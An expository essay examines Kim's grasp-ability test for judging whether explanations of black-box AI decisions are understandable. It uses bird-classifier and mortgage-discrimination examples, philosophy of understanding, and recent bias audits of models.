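# Criteria for judging whether explanations of black-box model decisions are understandable

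## What makes an explanation of a model's decision understandable, and not only correct?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field of research that tries to give people reasons for the outputs of AI systems. When a bank's model rejects a loan application or a hospital's model flags a scan, the applicant or the doctor wants to know why. The field uses "explanation" loosely for any reply they get, including a sentence, a table of weights, an example or a picture. An explanation can describe the model accurately and still leave its audience, the particular people it is for, unable to say why the model made that decision. Some researchers have therefore proposed judging explanations by what an audience can do with them. Tae Wan Kim (2018) made a short and unusually explicit proposal of this kind in *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability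 test*, and it raises most of the questions that apply to any such criterion.

### Black-box models and the explanations people get

A model is a black box when the people who use it, or are affected by its decisions, cannot follow how it gets from input to output. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, include deep neural networks in this class, along with random forests and XGBoost, two methods that combine many decision trees. An engineer can have every number inside a network and still not understand why it made a particular decision, so secrecy is not the main problem. The philosopher Andrés Páez (2019) makes this point about training data, weights and network structure in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*. Opacity also depends on the observer, since some fairly simple models are opaque only to people without the right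 background.

Most explanations of black-box decisions are post hoc, meaning that a separate method produces them after the decision. This explainer is a second system added to the model, and Martens and colleagues find it ironic that the remedy for one complicated technical layer is another. These explanations reach their audience in a handful of forms.

Feature weights are among the most common kinds of explanation. Each piece of the input (an income figure, a word, a pixel) gets a score for how much it contributed to the output. LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), alters the input in small ways, records how the output changes, and fits a simple model that imitates the black box for inputs close to the original. The weights come from this simple model. SHAP uses Shapley values from game theory, which divide a total payout among players according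 to what each contributed (Mattioli, Cinà and Pelillo, 2024, *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens*). The features are the players, and the model's output is the payout.

An explanation can also be a rule. One strict version, the abductive explanation, is a minimal set of facts about the input that guarantees the output. If a low income and a recent default are enough for a refusal, the model would refuse the applicant whatever else was in the file.

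Other methods explain a decision by showing the training examples that the model treats as most similar to the new case. Páez traces one version to 1999 work by Rich Caruana and colleagues, who intended it for clinics because doctors often cite case studies to justify what they do.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. For example, the bank would have approved the loan if the applicant's income had been above $3,000. Such an explanation can be much shorter than a list of weights. Martens and colleagues imagine a rejected applicant who receives SHAP scores for a hundred features, when an extra $200 of income alone would have brought approval. But whoever gives a short explanation can choose what to leave out. In another of their examples, the bank offers a counterfactual about income, job tenure and loan size without disclosing that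 a man with the same file would have got the loan.

Language models can also generate self-explanations, which are accounts in words of why they gave an answer. This form of explanation looks the most like the reason a person would give. Páez says that natural-language explanations in general come closer than any other method to the causal explanations of science and everyday life, but that their plausibility doesn't guarantee their truth.

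All of these answer a question about the model, which readers can easily confuse with a question about the world. Martens and colleagues separate "why did the system deny me credit" from "why am I not credit-worthy". A model may predict well from a stand-in for the real cause, such as a postcode, and a correct explanation of its decision will then sound like a bad theory of who repays loans. An applicant who expects an account of her own finances may reject the explanation for that reason alone.

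### Correct answers and good answers

Two of the faults that Martens and colleagues list show the difference between an incorrect explanation and one that its reader can't understand. An explanation that includes employment stability as a factor is incorrect if the model never uses it. A SHAP explanation sent to an applicant with no technical training may be correct in every entry, but Martens and colleagues still count it as a bad explanation because the applicant cannot understand it.

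Whether "bad" is the right word there depends on what an explanation is, and philosophers of science have disagreed about that for decades. Kim sorts their theories into two groups. Non-pragmatic theories define an explanation as the correct answer to a why-question, regardless of the audience. Pragmatic theories define it as a good answer for someone to give to a certain audience.

Kim gives the example of a kindergartner who asks a biomedical researcher why his older brother has Down's syndrome. The researcher hands him a recent scientific paper on the role of chromosome 21, which the boy cannot understand. On a non-pragmatic theory, the explanation is fine because the paper's content is correct, and the failure is the boy's. On a pragmatic theory, the researcher has given him a poor explanation, even if the same paper would be a good one for a colleague. People who hold non-pragmatic theories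 usually also think that each phenomenon has one true explanation, while those who hold pragmatic theories usually think it can have several, for people who know different things.

Even educated adults can be given a correct explanation of a model's decision and still be unable to state the reason for it. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed people with university degrees a series of curves and asked them to predict how a simulated AI would classify each one. Heatmaps marked the part of the curve that determined the classification. In the group whose heatmaps were correct by construction, the average participant predicted 69% of the classifications correctly, where guessing would give 50%, and only 14 of 51 could name the pattern that the AI used. This does not show that correct explanations are useless, because the heatmaps marked only where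 to look and left people to work out what mattered there.

None of this refutes non-pragmatic theories of explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* gives a parallel case, in which the equations of general relativity explain the bending of starlight to a physicist but mean nothing to a layperson. Carl Hempel and Wesley Salmon, two leading non-pragmatic theorists, accepted that explanation has this practical side but did not think a theory of explanation had to include it. The entry makes the fair criticism that defenders of pragmatic theories tend to argue as if this observation alone proved them right. They would need to show that what counts as an explanation still varies with people's interests even after the question is fully specified.

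Kim's argument does not depend on the stronger claim, because it concerns the purpose of XAI. The practical, legal and ethical demands for explanations come largely from what human users may legitimately expect, and an explanation that those users cannot understand does not meet these demands, whatever its scientific merit. Someone could hold a non-pragmatic theory of explanation in physics and still accept this argument.

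Audiences matter in another way too, because they settle which question is on the table. Bas van Fraassen, whose 1980 book *The Scientific Image* contains one of the best-known pragmatic accounts, treated a why-question as a question about one outcome in contrast to others. An applicant may want to know why the bank refused her when it approved her last year, or why it refused her when it approved her neighbour. The same file calls for different answers. Non-pragmatic theories can accept this much without strain, since the contrast only spells out more exactly what needs explaining. (Peter Achinstein, another defender of the pragmatic approach, argued in *The Pragmatic Character of Explanation* that van Fraassen's theory was not genuinely pragmatic at all, so the labels are less tidy than Kim's two definitions suggest.)

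The usual objection to pragmatic theories is that they accept too many things as explanations. Philip Kitcher and Salmon argued that van Fraassen had put no limit on what may count as relevant, so the position of the stars could "explain" the hour of a person's death to anyone interested in astral influence. Van Fraassen can reply that current science rules such relations out, but then the limit comes mostly from current science rather than from his theory. Kim sees the same danger in XAI, and asks why we shouldn't offer oncologists a hypnotising explanation if the aim is only to get more of them to trust a diagnostic model.

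It matters whose goals an explanation serves. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) proposes that an explanation is good to the extent that it helps the listener achieve their own goals. A doctor who wants to treat patients well gains nothing from hypnosis, so this criterion excludes at least the simple form of Kim's example. It offers less protection against such cases when the listener wants reassurance.

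According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), Hempel kept understanding at a distance from explanation because understanding was then seen as a subjective feeling of familiarity. An answer can remove someone's puzzlement and still be worthless, and conspiracy theories give their followers a strong sense of having understood. The philosopher Henk de Regt later distinguished this feeling from understanding itself and argued that it is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. A theory can therefore judge an explanation by whether its audience understands, without relying on whether they feel satisfied. Kim's test does this by defining understanding as the ability to answer what-if questions, with further conditions on accuracy and luck.

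### Knowing why and understanding why

Understanding is an ability, and a person can have the right answer without it. Kim illustrates this with a case from the philosophical collection *Explaining Understanding* (2016). A climate scientist tells her young son that the earth's average surface temperature has risen since the middle of the twentieth century because of increasing concentrations of greenhouse gases. She is right, and he has good reason to believe her, so he may be said to know why the temperature has risen. But he does not understand why, because he can only repeat her sentence when asked to say more.

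According to Kim, the boy has no idea how the gases lead to the warming. Philosophers often say that such a person has not "grasped" the explanation, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* notes that they often leave unclear whether the word is a metaphor and what exactly a person grasps. Kim gives the word a practical meaning, which is that once the boy knows the mechanism, he can answer questions about hypothetical situations, such as what would have happened to the temperature if the concentrations had not gone up.

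That question is rather easy. A quick child could infer the answer from the word "because" without any idea of how the atmosphere works, and Kim says only that a right answer would "tentatively" show a grasp of the explanation. Páez gives a similar case with an adult and harder questions. A man has heard from serious newspapers and science programmes that greenhouse gases are warming the planet, but he has never thought about the mechanism. He cannot say what would happen to temperatures if all human activity stopped, or if a volcano erupted on the scale of Krakatoa, and repeating what he has heard will not help him.

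Some philosophers deny that knowing why and understanding why are different states. A view that goes back to Aristotle equates understanding why something is so with knowing its cause. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a recent defence by Paulina Sliwa, who holds that ordinary, statable knowledge is both necessary and sufficient for understanding. A defender of this view has to say either that the boy does understand, if only a little, or that he does not really know why. For judging explanations of models, the gap between repeating a reason and being able to apply it matters more than what we call it. An applicant who can accurately tell her family that her employment history was too short, but cannot tell whether another six months in the job would have made a difference, is in the same position as the boy.

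### Three ways to judge an explanation

People who want to know whether an explanation is any good have broadly three options.

- Measure its fidelity: compute how closely the explanation matches what the model computes or how it behaves.
- Ask or observe users: collect people's ratings of the explanation, or watch how well they predict, decide or work with it.
- Test the audience's grasp: check whether the people it is for can use the reason to answer what-if questions about the decision, and not by luck.

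The kindergartner's paper would fare differently under each test. It would pass a check on accuracy alone, because its content is accurate. If someone asked the boy, he might well say that he liked it. But a single what-if question about chromosomes would show that he didn't understand it.

*Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026), a review of medical applications, defines fidelity (usually called "faithfulness" in work on language models) as how well an explanation approximates the black-box model's predictions. Fidelity therefore doesn't depend on whether the person who receives the explanation understands it. Baer and colleagues point out that the field has mostly assumed, without testing it, that greater fidelity brings greater understanding. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) similarly argues that existing metrics largely assess explanations against the model's behaviour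 and seldom measure whether the person evaluating an explanation understood it.

The line between observing users and testing their understanding is less clear. Many user studies measure simulatability, which is how well an observer can predict a model's outputs. Predicting the output for an altered input is very close to answering one of Kim's what-if questions. Simulatability is also linked to faithfulness, and *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) treats it as a special case of faithfulness in which the predictor must be a person or a language model acting as judge.

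Most of the field still evaluates explanations with measures that don't involve people. Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, worked with a librarian to collect 18,254 papers with keywords about explainability or interpretability. Only 253 used terms that suggested human involvement in an evaluation, and 128 (0.7% of the total) had run a human study. A keyword search this broad presumably includes many papers that don't claim to offer understandable explanations, so the share among papers that do should be higher, but the count doesn't show how much higher.

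## What does the grasp-ability test ask of an explanation?

Kim wrote the test for black-box models, and its definition has two steps. An explanation E is good to the extent that an audience S is able to understand that "x because y". S understands that "x because y", in turn, to the extent that three conditions hold:

- Counterfactual condition: S can answer the what-if questions that matter in the context, about how the result would have differed had things been different.
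- Accuracy condition, or in Kim's words the "moderate factative condition": the statements, diagrams or graphs that make up "x because y" are reasonably accurate.
- No-luck condition: S does not get the answers right by luck.

In a loan case, x might be the refusal and y the applicant's short employment history. The words "to the extent that" mean that an explanation can be more or less good. Explanations don't have to be sentences. Kim mentions planetarium images as a way to explain retrograde motion (the apparent backward drift of a planet across the sky), and prefers pictures when they help people answer the questions better.

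Kim focuses mostly on the counterfactual condition, which comes from theories that say understanding a reason means being able to do certain things with it. An explanation is accurate if it corresponds to the AI's internal workings. Some simplification is allowed, but philosophers disagree about how much. To rule out luck, an examiner asks variations of the same question, or several different ones, and checks whether the answers are consistently right.

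Kim defines "x because y" as a correlation between x and y, plus the fact that "your x happens to be very high". This swaps the letters, since x is now a fact about the applicant. More importantly, a correlation is weaker than a "because", and this is where Kim's mortgage example goes wrong. Two things can rise and fall together even though changing one does nothing to the other, so someone who has learned only the correlation can't yet answer a what-if question.

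Examining the audience was unusual at the time. *Metrics for Explainable AI*, also from 2018, instead offers an "Explanation Goodness Checklist" that researchers or domain experts use to judge other people's explanations in advance. They answer yes or no to items such as whether the explanation is satisfying, has enough detail, and lets them know how trustworthy the software is. An expert could answer yes to every item for an explanation that a loan applicant cannot use.

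### The hypnotising explanation

Kim's conditions are a response to the hypnotising explanation, which would count as excellent if the only goal were for more oncologists to trust an AI's diagnoses. A non-pragmatic theory would exclude that explanation, but it would also allow a research paper to count as a good explanation for a kindergartner. Kim still judges an explanation by its effect on its audience, but tests whether they can answer questions that have right and wrong answers instead of whether they trust the model. The hypnotised oncologists would fail this test because they would trust the diagnosis without knowing whether the model would have made it for a tumour half the size.

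A designer can get much of the same effect without hypnosis or false statements. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, built a model that predicted that Black men would fail the bar exam and everyone else would pass. It was right 93.7% of the time, while predicting a pass for everyone would have been right 94.8% of the time. All 83 participants saw eight candidates with the model's predictions. One group got little else, another also got accuracy statistics, and a third got those statistics plus charts of the candidate's scores and profiles of similar candidates. All of this information was correct, but none of it revealed what the model used to make its predictions.

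The group with the most material agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other two groups. They were also more satisfied with the explanation, and they trusted the model more than the group with the least material did. Nobody fully identified what the model relied on, and Correll and colleagues credited only three people with a partial understanding. The samples were small and the model was an extreme case. Still, a fact-checker would have found nothing wrong with the explanation, while asking whether the model would have passed this man if he were white would probably have exposed the problem. The experiment did not include such a what-if question, so the participants' written comments are the closest evidence.

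Language models make persuasive explanations easy to produce. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations that justified an AI's answer after the fact made it harder for users to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Only explanations that included arguments for and against the answer reduced false trust below its level when users saw no explanation.

More trust isn't always a bad sign. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports a study of 76 dermatologists whose balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on harmless moles) was 2.8 percentage points higher with an explained AI than with a standard one. The explanations were valuable to these doctors, but the improvement doesn't show whether they could have said what would change the AI's diagnosis, which is what Kim's test measures.

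Some readers see the danger in Kim's proposal itself. *Reviewing the Need for Explainable Artificial Intelligence (xAI)* (2020) treats the test as one side of a trade-off between complete explanations and understandable ones, and warns that people's preference for simple descriptions can lead researchers to build persuasive systems instead of transparent ones. The accuracy condition should prevent this, but only if somebody checks the explanation against the model, which does not happen in either of Kim's two examples.

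### The cardinal and the scarlet tanager

The bird example is based on a real program, described in *Generating Counterfactual Explanations with Natural Language* (Hendricks, Hu and colleagues, 2018), that explains why a picture of a bird does not show a similar species. The program collects phrases that typically distinguish the other species, checks which of them don't fit the picture, and turns a missing feature into a sentence such as "This is not a Scarlet Tanager because it does not have black wings."

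In Kim's version, the audience gets an explanation of this kind for a picture of a cardinal. They can gather from it that the algorithm has learned to treat scarlet tanagers as red birds with pointy beaks, black eyes and black wings, and cardinals as the same without the black wings. The bird in the picture has no black wings, so the algorithm classified it as a cardinal. (Kim's text says "scarlet" at this point, evidently by mistake.) The examiner then asks, "What if the bird had black wings, other things equal?" and offers three answers:

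- (a) it is more likely to be a cardinal
- (b) it is less likely to be a cardinal
- (c) it is more likely to be a scarlet tanager

Kim marks only (b) as correct, and the explanation is good only if the audience confidently chooses it. But (c) also follows from the explanation. If black wings are all that separates the two species, adding them makes the bird more likely to be a tanager, and someone who picks (c) has arguably understood more of the explanation than someone who picks (b). One could defend Kim's marking by pointing out that the picture collection covers 200 species, so the likelihood the cardinal loses might go to a third species, but the audience couldn't learn that from the explanation.

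Even (b) is less certain than it seems. *Grounding Visual Explanations* (2018), a related paper that uses the same pair of birds, gives "red bird" and "black face" as the reasons for classifying a cardinal as a cardinal. A red bird with a black face and black wings has features of both species. The classifier's choice would depend on how much weight it gives to each feature, which the sentence about wings doesn't give.

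Hendricks and colleagues considered altering the pictures and watching how the output changed, but they judged it too hard to change the colour of a wing in a natural photograph and worked with descriptions instead. We therefore don't know what the classifier would do with an altered picture. The group says its text is not meant to reflect the network's internal reasoning. An earlier paper from the same group, *Generating Visual Explanations* (Hendricks, Akata and colleagues, 2016), distinguishes "introspection" explanations, which describe how the model arrives at its output, from "justification" explanations, which describe how the visible evidence fits that output. The group chose to produce justifications because people without technical training may find them more useful.

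Their two measurements fit that choice. One checked how often the program named a feature as missing when human descriptions of the picture said it was there. The best version did so in 7.37% of cases, against 16.26% when the program picked features at random. The other added the missing feature to a written description of the bird and gave this to a second classifier, which takes only text as input. That classifier's accuracy fell from 54.38% to 36.62%. This is a kind of what-if test, but on a different model from the one that classified the photograph. A person who chooses (b) has therefore understood a sentence about birds, but may not have learned anything about the classifier that was supposed to be explained. The explanation was a poor choice of example under Kim's own accuracy condition.

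A later paper, *Generating Natural Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, suggests how to fill the gap. It changes the description of one class to include attributes of another, generates images from the altered text, and runs the classifier on them. An examiner could use this method to answer the question about black wings, provided that the generated bird differs only in its wings.

### The rejected mortgage applicant

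The mortgage example is adapted from Bostrom and Yudkowsky's *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2014). In their story, a rejected applicant sues a bank for racial discrimination, and the bank replies that its algorithm is never given the applicants' race. Yet when someone submits ten equally qualified applicants, the algorithm accepts the white ones and rejects the black ones. If the model is simple enough to inspect, an auditor may find that it uses the addresses of people who were born or used to live in poor areas.

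In Kim's version, a black applicant complains after a rejection, and the bank submits ten fake applications, five from white applicants and five from black ones, that human evaluators have judged to be as good as the real one. The AI accepts all five white applications and two of the five black ones. After more investigation, the bank reports that the AI had learned two correlations, one between African American names and postcodes with high poverty rates, and the other between poverty rates and repayment. To test whether the applicant understands this, the examiner asks, "What if your name sounded more like a White?" The applicant can answer that approval would be more likely or less likely, and Kim says the first answer is correct.

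The ten applications are weak evidence to begin with. The AI refused three of them, and there are 120 ways to choose three applications out of ten. In 10 of those 120, all three refusals fall on black applicants. So if race had nothing to do with the outcome, a split this lopsided against black applicants would still turn up by chance with a probability of 10/120, or about 8%. Counting splits that are equally lopsided in the other direction doubles this to about 17%. Both figures miss the 5% cutoff that Kim mentions later in the paper as a familiar convention in the sciences. (In the original story, if five of the ten applicants were white, the probability of a perfect split would be 1 in 252.)

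The bank could have learned more from fewer applications by sending the same one twice and changing only the name. If the model always gives the same output for the same input, a single pair with different outcomes proves that the name mattered for that application. Kim's ten applications are only "equally qualified", so they may differ in ways that affected the model's output but that the human evaluators missed.

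The question about the name is the bigger difficulty. If the model relies on the postcode, it would refuse the same application again under a different name. The right answer would then be "no difference", which isn't among the options.

A simple scoring model makes the point exact. Kim and Routledge (2022), in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, describe a lender's model that multiplies each fact about an applicant by a weight and adds up the results:

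score = (weight of name × name) + (weight of postcode × postcode) + …

If only the name changes, the score changes by the name's weight times the size of the change. If that weight is zero, the score stays the same, however strongly names and postcodes are correlated in the population. If the model has no access to postcodes and uses names as a proxy for them, the weight is not zero and Kim's answer may well be right. The bank's explanation fits either model. Kim and Routledge seem aware of the general risk, since they warn that a literal list of a few factors can hide a model's use of some correlation to discriminate, in their example against women.

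An applicant might also take the mortgage question to be about a typical person with a white-sounding name. People with such names tend to live in other postcodes, so the applicant would rightly expect a better result. The words "other things equal" rule out this reading of the bird question, but the mortgage question has no such phrase.

Recent audits have tested language models with both kinds of question. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) changed only the names on job applications, credit files and emergency cases, and sent them to five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a significant difference after correction for multiple testing. The only hint of an effect in hiring was a 0.047-point rating advantage for Black applicants on a five-point scale. The audit could have missed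 small effects, but it found no evidence that a whiter-sounding name would help an applicant get a loan from these models.

Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) found a different result for neighbourhoods in *Hidden in the Reasons*. They showed each of 8,373 real mortgage applications to four small open models twice, once with figures from its actual neighbourhood and once with figures from a mostly white neighbourhood of similar income in the same metropolitan area. The applicant's finances stayed the same, and the prompts never stated anyone's race. Three of the four models refused applications more often with the original figures. The widest gap was for mostly Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B refused 54.7% of applications with the original figures and 34.0% with the substituted ones. The mortgage prompts left out credit scores, which may have made the neighbourhood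 count for more. The two audits also used different models, so they can't show that any single model ignores names and uses neighbourhoods, but they make it hard to assume that testing a model on one settles how it treats the other.

### Taking the answers from the model

In both of his examples, Kim works out the right answer from the explanation. This defeats much of the test's purpose, because if the explanation is false, the answers used for marking are false too. Suppose a bank tells an applicant that it rejected them because of their income, when its model relied on their postcode. If the applicant says that a higher income would have brought approval, the examiner marks this correct because it matches the explanation.

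The models in the mortgage audit gave reasons that would mislead an applicant in this way. Agarwal and colleagues compared the reasons given when a model refused both versions of an application. For Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, Llama-3.1-8B cited collateral in 39.7% of the original versions and 25.4% of the white versions, although the ratio of loan to property value was identical. A model adapted for finance cited credit history more often for Black neighbourhoods in Georgia, although the prompt contained no credit history. An applicant who believed that reason would expect a cleaner credit record to help, and an answer key based on the explanation would mark that expectation correct.

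So the answer key has to come from running the model. The examiner changes the input as the question describes, records the new output, and only then marks the audience's answers. The bank in this example would run the application again with a higher income, get another refusal, and mark the applicant's answer wrong. The explanation caused the error, so its score drops. The counterfactual condition therefore overlaps with the accuracy condition, since a false explanation tends to lead its audience to wrong predictions.

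*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) includes a test of this kind among five experiments on a model that forecasts a household's electricity use. Language models stood in for human readers, and in this test they had to predict how the forecast would respond to changed inputs. Written explanations did not improve accuracy in any of the five tasks, but they raised the language models' confidence. A control condition linked this rise to the presence of a text rather than its content. The language models might have scored much higher if their answers had been marked against the explanations themselves.

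An examiner who runs the model still has to decide what stays fixed. In the mortgage audit's prompts, for example, income and the ratio of debt to income were separate entries. Raising only the income describes someone whose debts grew in proportion, but most applicants who ask "what if I earned more?" are picturing the same debts. Access is also a problem, because the bank can run its model as often as it likes and the applicant usually can't run it at all.

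### What Kim leaves open

Kim's paper is a short conceptual proposal and reports no experiment. Nobody answered the bird question or the mortgage question, so the paper contains no evidence that the test can be used to distinguish good explanations from bad ones.

Kim also doesn't say who chooses the questions. They have to be relevant to the context, but a bank and a rejected applicant will disagree about what is relevant. A bank that wrote its own test could ask about income and job tenure and never mention names. A coin toss would pass the mortgage question half the time. Kim suggests asking several questions to guard against luck, but doesn't say how many.

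A further problem is that the mortgage applicant had already accused the bank of racial discrimination before hearing any explanation, and would surely have said then that a whiter name would help. The applicant's answer, if it is right, may therefore not come from the explanation. The obvious way to find out would be to compare the applicant's answer with those of people who haven't seen the explanation, but Kim's definition doesn't call for this.

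Finally, Kim writes of maximising the audience's "grasp-ability score", and of a minimum score that regulators might set for each field, but does not say how to combine the three conditions into one number. The choice of formula can change which explanation scores higher. Suppose the audience for one explanation gets 90% of the questions right, but the explanation is only 60% accurate on some agreed scale, while the figures for another are 70% and 80%. Their averages are equal. Multiplying the figures puts the second slightly ahead (0.56 to 0.54), a minimum accuracy of 70% would disqualify the first, and counting only right answers would put the first well ahead. Luck is hard to fit into any of these formulas because it is a reason to doubt the share of right answers, not another quantity to combine with it.

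Some of these details may have been left out deliberately. In their later article, Kim and Routledge argue that explanations given after a decision should not have to meet any single standard except intelligibility and relevance. But anyone who wants to run the test has to settle the details, and a proposal for a different audience gives an idea of how many there are. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) want the people who decide whether to deploy an advanced AI system to show that they understand four things: the system in its setting, the argument that it is safe, the decision itself, and how they have framed it. For each of these, the decision-makers have to explain, reason, predict, challenge and revise, and record what they have not grasped and whether it matters. Barrett and colleagues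 devised tests for every combination, but no one has taken them yet.

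## Which abilities show that someone understands why a decision was made?

Kim's counterfactual condition belongs to a family of views that tie understanding to ability. Exams rely on the same idea. Barman, Caron and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines* that we usually find out whether people understand something by asking them questions or setting them exercises, and rarely by inspecting the workings of their minds. Asking people to rate their own understanding works less well. When the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil had people draw explanatory diagrams of everyday objects, they found that people systematically overrated their understanding of those objects.

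Philosophers disagree about which abilities matter. *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (Speith, Crook and colleagues, 2024) describes a rejected job application that can be used to compare their answers. A company uses an AI system to rank applicants by their CVs and cognitive test results, and a hiring manager uses the ranking to decide whom to interview. The system ranks an applicant named April tenth, and she is rejected. The paper doesn't give the reason, so suppose it was that her CV showed no experience of managing people.

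### From what-if questions to six abilities

The philosopher James Woodward argued in 2003 that an explanation has to answer "what-if-things-had-been-different" questions. April's lack of management experience explains her rejection only if the system would have ranked her differently had she had some. Such questions can look back ("What if I'd had two years of management experience?") or forward ("What if I get two years of experience and apply again?"), and Barman and colleagues would ask both. The answers may differ because the company may have retrained its model by the time April applies again.

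Woodward's theory is about what an explanation must contain, and Stephen Grimm applies a similar idea to the person who grasps it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks this person can work out how changing one part of a system would or would not affect the other parts. So if April expects a longer list of hobbies to lead to a better rank, she has misunderstood something about the system, even if she also knows that management experience would help.

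Alison Hills gives a more detailed account, with six abilities that a person needs in order to understand why something is so. In this case, April would have to be able to:

1. follow the hiring manager's explanation that her lack of management experience led to the rejection
2. give that explanation in her own words
3. conclude from a CV like hers, without management experience, that the applicant will probably get a rejection
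4. conclude from a similar CV with management experience that the applicant will probably get an interview
5. identify the missing experience as the reason when she hears of her rejection
6. identify the right reason for the result in a similar case, such as a friend's invitation to an interview

According to Hills, someone must have all of these abilities to understand why, although she accepts that people can have each one to a greater or lesser degree. Kim's what-if questions directly test only the fourth. April could answer them well and still fail at the sixth, for example by attributing her friend's invitation to management experience when the reason was high test results.

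The list may be too strict. An applicant who struggles with the language may be unable to put the reason into words but still understand it. The philosopher Maya Krishnan objects more generally that abilities are more plausibly a result of being able to interpret a system than what interpreting it consists of. Speith and colleagues concede that abilities may not capture the whole concept of understanding, but defend them as a useful way to specify what people need. An understanding that April can't express won't help her much if she wants to challenge her rejection.

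### Could understanding be knowledge after all?

Paulina Sliwa's view that ordinary, statable knowledge is enough for understanding directly challenges Hills. A defender of this view could say that April's extra abilities are only extra knowledge. If she can tell that six months of management experience would not have been enough, she knows one more fact than somebody who can't. Hills replies that a person could have the additional facts and still lack the good judgement to form new true beliefs. For example, April could memorise the system's results for a hundred altered CVs and still might have no idea what to say about the next one.

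Some philosophers, however, think that knowing how to do something is itself knowledge of facts. Hills answers that even if understanding were knowledge of this kind, it would be very unlike ordinary knowledge of facts. Grimm takes a position in between, holding that understanding is knowledge of causes but resembles an ability more than knowledge of a statement. The disagreement makes little difference to how a test is designed. If April answers a new question wrongly, she lacks either a fact or an ability, and in both cases the examiner has to ask a question whose answer nobody has told her.

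Christoph Kelp objects to the ability view by imagining an agent that knows everything, and so seems to understand everything, but never draws an inference or makes a prediction. If this agent does understand, understanding can't consist in manipulating ideas. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that people who tie understanding to ability already doubt that knowing all the facts is enough, so they have no reason to accept that the agent understands. One can also reply that people keep abilities they aren't using. A sleeping pianist can still play the piano, and Kelp's agent may be able to answer any what-if question although it never does. Kelp would need an agent that couldn't answer even if it tried, and it is much harder to believe that such an agent understands everything.

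Kelp's own theory measures understanding by how complete and well connected a person's knowledge is. But he says that whether someone simply counts as understanding a subject depends on whether they know enough to be likely to succeed at the tasks that matter in the context, provided they have the necessary skills. So even on Kelp's theory, an examiner has a reason to set tasks. Hubert and Malfatti (2023), in *Towards Ideal Understanding*, also deny that grasping and novel predictions are reasonable conditions for ideal understanding. But a rejected applicant needs far less than ideal understanding, and her failure to predict new cases can be good evidence that she understands little, whether or not prediction is part of understanding.

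Kareem Khalifa argues that understanding takes more than answering what-if questions. A person must have a true belief that one thing explains another, and must have reached it through reliable abilities that include evaluating explanations. Critics use cases of luck to dispute the requirement to evaluate explanations. On his account, April would need to weigh her missing management experience against rival explanations, such as a poor test result or a gap in her CV. An examiner could test this by giving her all three explanations and the results of other applicants, then asking which explanation fits.

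April has only her own file and whatever the company tells her, so she may be unable to rule out the rivals even if she reasons well. An auditor who can run the system is better able to do this. If a test required everyone to have Khalifa's ability, many applicants would fail because they lacked evidence, rather than because the explanation was bad.

### What an applicant, an auditor and a developer need

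Speith and colleagues draw on philosophy, psychology, education and AI research to sort abilities into six clusters, roughly from the least to the most demanding. They don't look for a single set of abilities that defines understanding.

| Ability | What it involves | Example from the hiring case |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing | Seeing what a piece of information stands for | The manager sees that "10" is April's place in the ranking |
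| Assessing | Judging when an output or a system is inadequate | April judges whether the system treated her unfairly |
| Predicting | Anticipating what the system will do | A job consultant predicts from experience how the system will rank April |
| Intervening | Changing the input or the system to reach a goal | April adds information that she knows will improve her rank |
| Explaining | Giving the causes of an output, or describing how the system's parts produce it | The manager tells April what led to her rejection |
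| Designing | Specifying the parts of a system and how they work together to meet its requirements | A developer builds a system that ranks applicants accurately and fairly |

Intervening and explaining rank at the same level, and the ranking of these abilities is only a tendency. For example, someone who knows too little about the job in question may be able to explain an output but not assess it. Designing is such a demanding standard that training a neural network doesn't meet it, because the developer still can't specify how the trained network works.

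After her rejection, April may want to know whether the system treated her unfairly. To find out, she has to assess what led to her result, especially whether a protected attribute such as her sex played a part. An external auditor, whom Speith and colleagues call Sam, has to judge the system as a whole. He needs to assess its statistics and reliably predict that its future outputs will meet the chosen standard of fairness. If the system is unfair, a developer has to intervene in its internal workings, which neither April nor Sam needs to be able to do.

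What-if questions about individual applicants suit April better than Sam. Suppose Sam judges the system by whether it recommends equal shares of the women and men who apply. Changing only an applicant's sex might never change their rank, yet the system could still recommend a smaller share of the women because fewer of them have the experience it favours. Sam could correctly answer "no difference" to every what-if question about sex and still miss the imbalance. The developer needs questions about how the system was built, such as what would happen to the rankings if the company trained the model without the cognitive tests.

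April's own needs also change with her purpose. Speith and colleagues show this with the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh's idea of informed self-advocacy, which includes pursuing your goals within a system of rules and holding decision-makers to account. Before April applies, being able to predict whether she'll get an interview may be enough. After a rejection, she needs to intervene to do better in the next round, so she has to reason backwards from an interview to the changes that would produce one. To hold the company to account, she has to assess whether the rejection was appropriate, and the manager may have to explain and justify the criteria. April could know that management experience would have changed the result and still not know whether the company should require it for a junior post.

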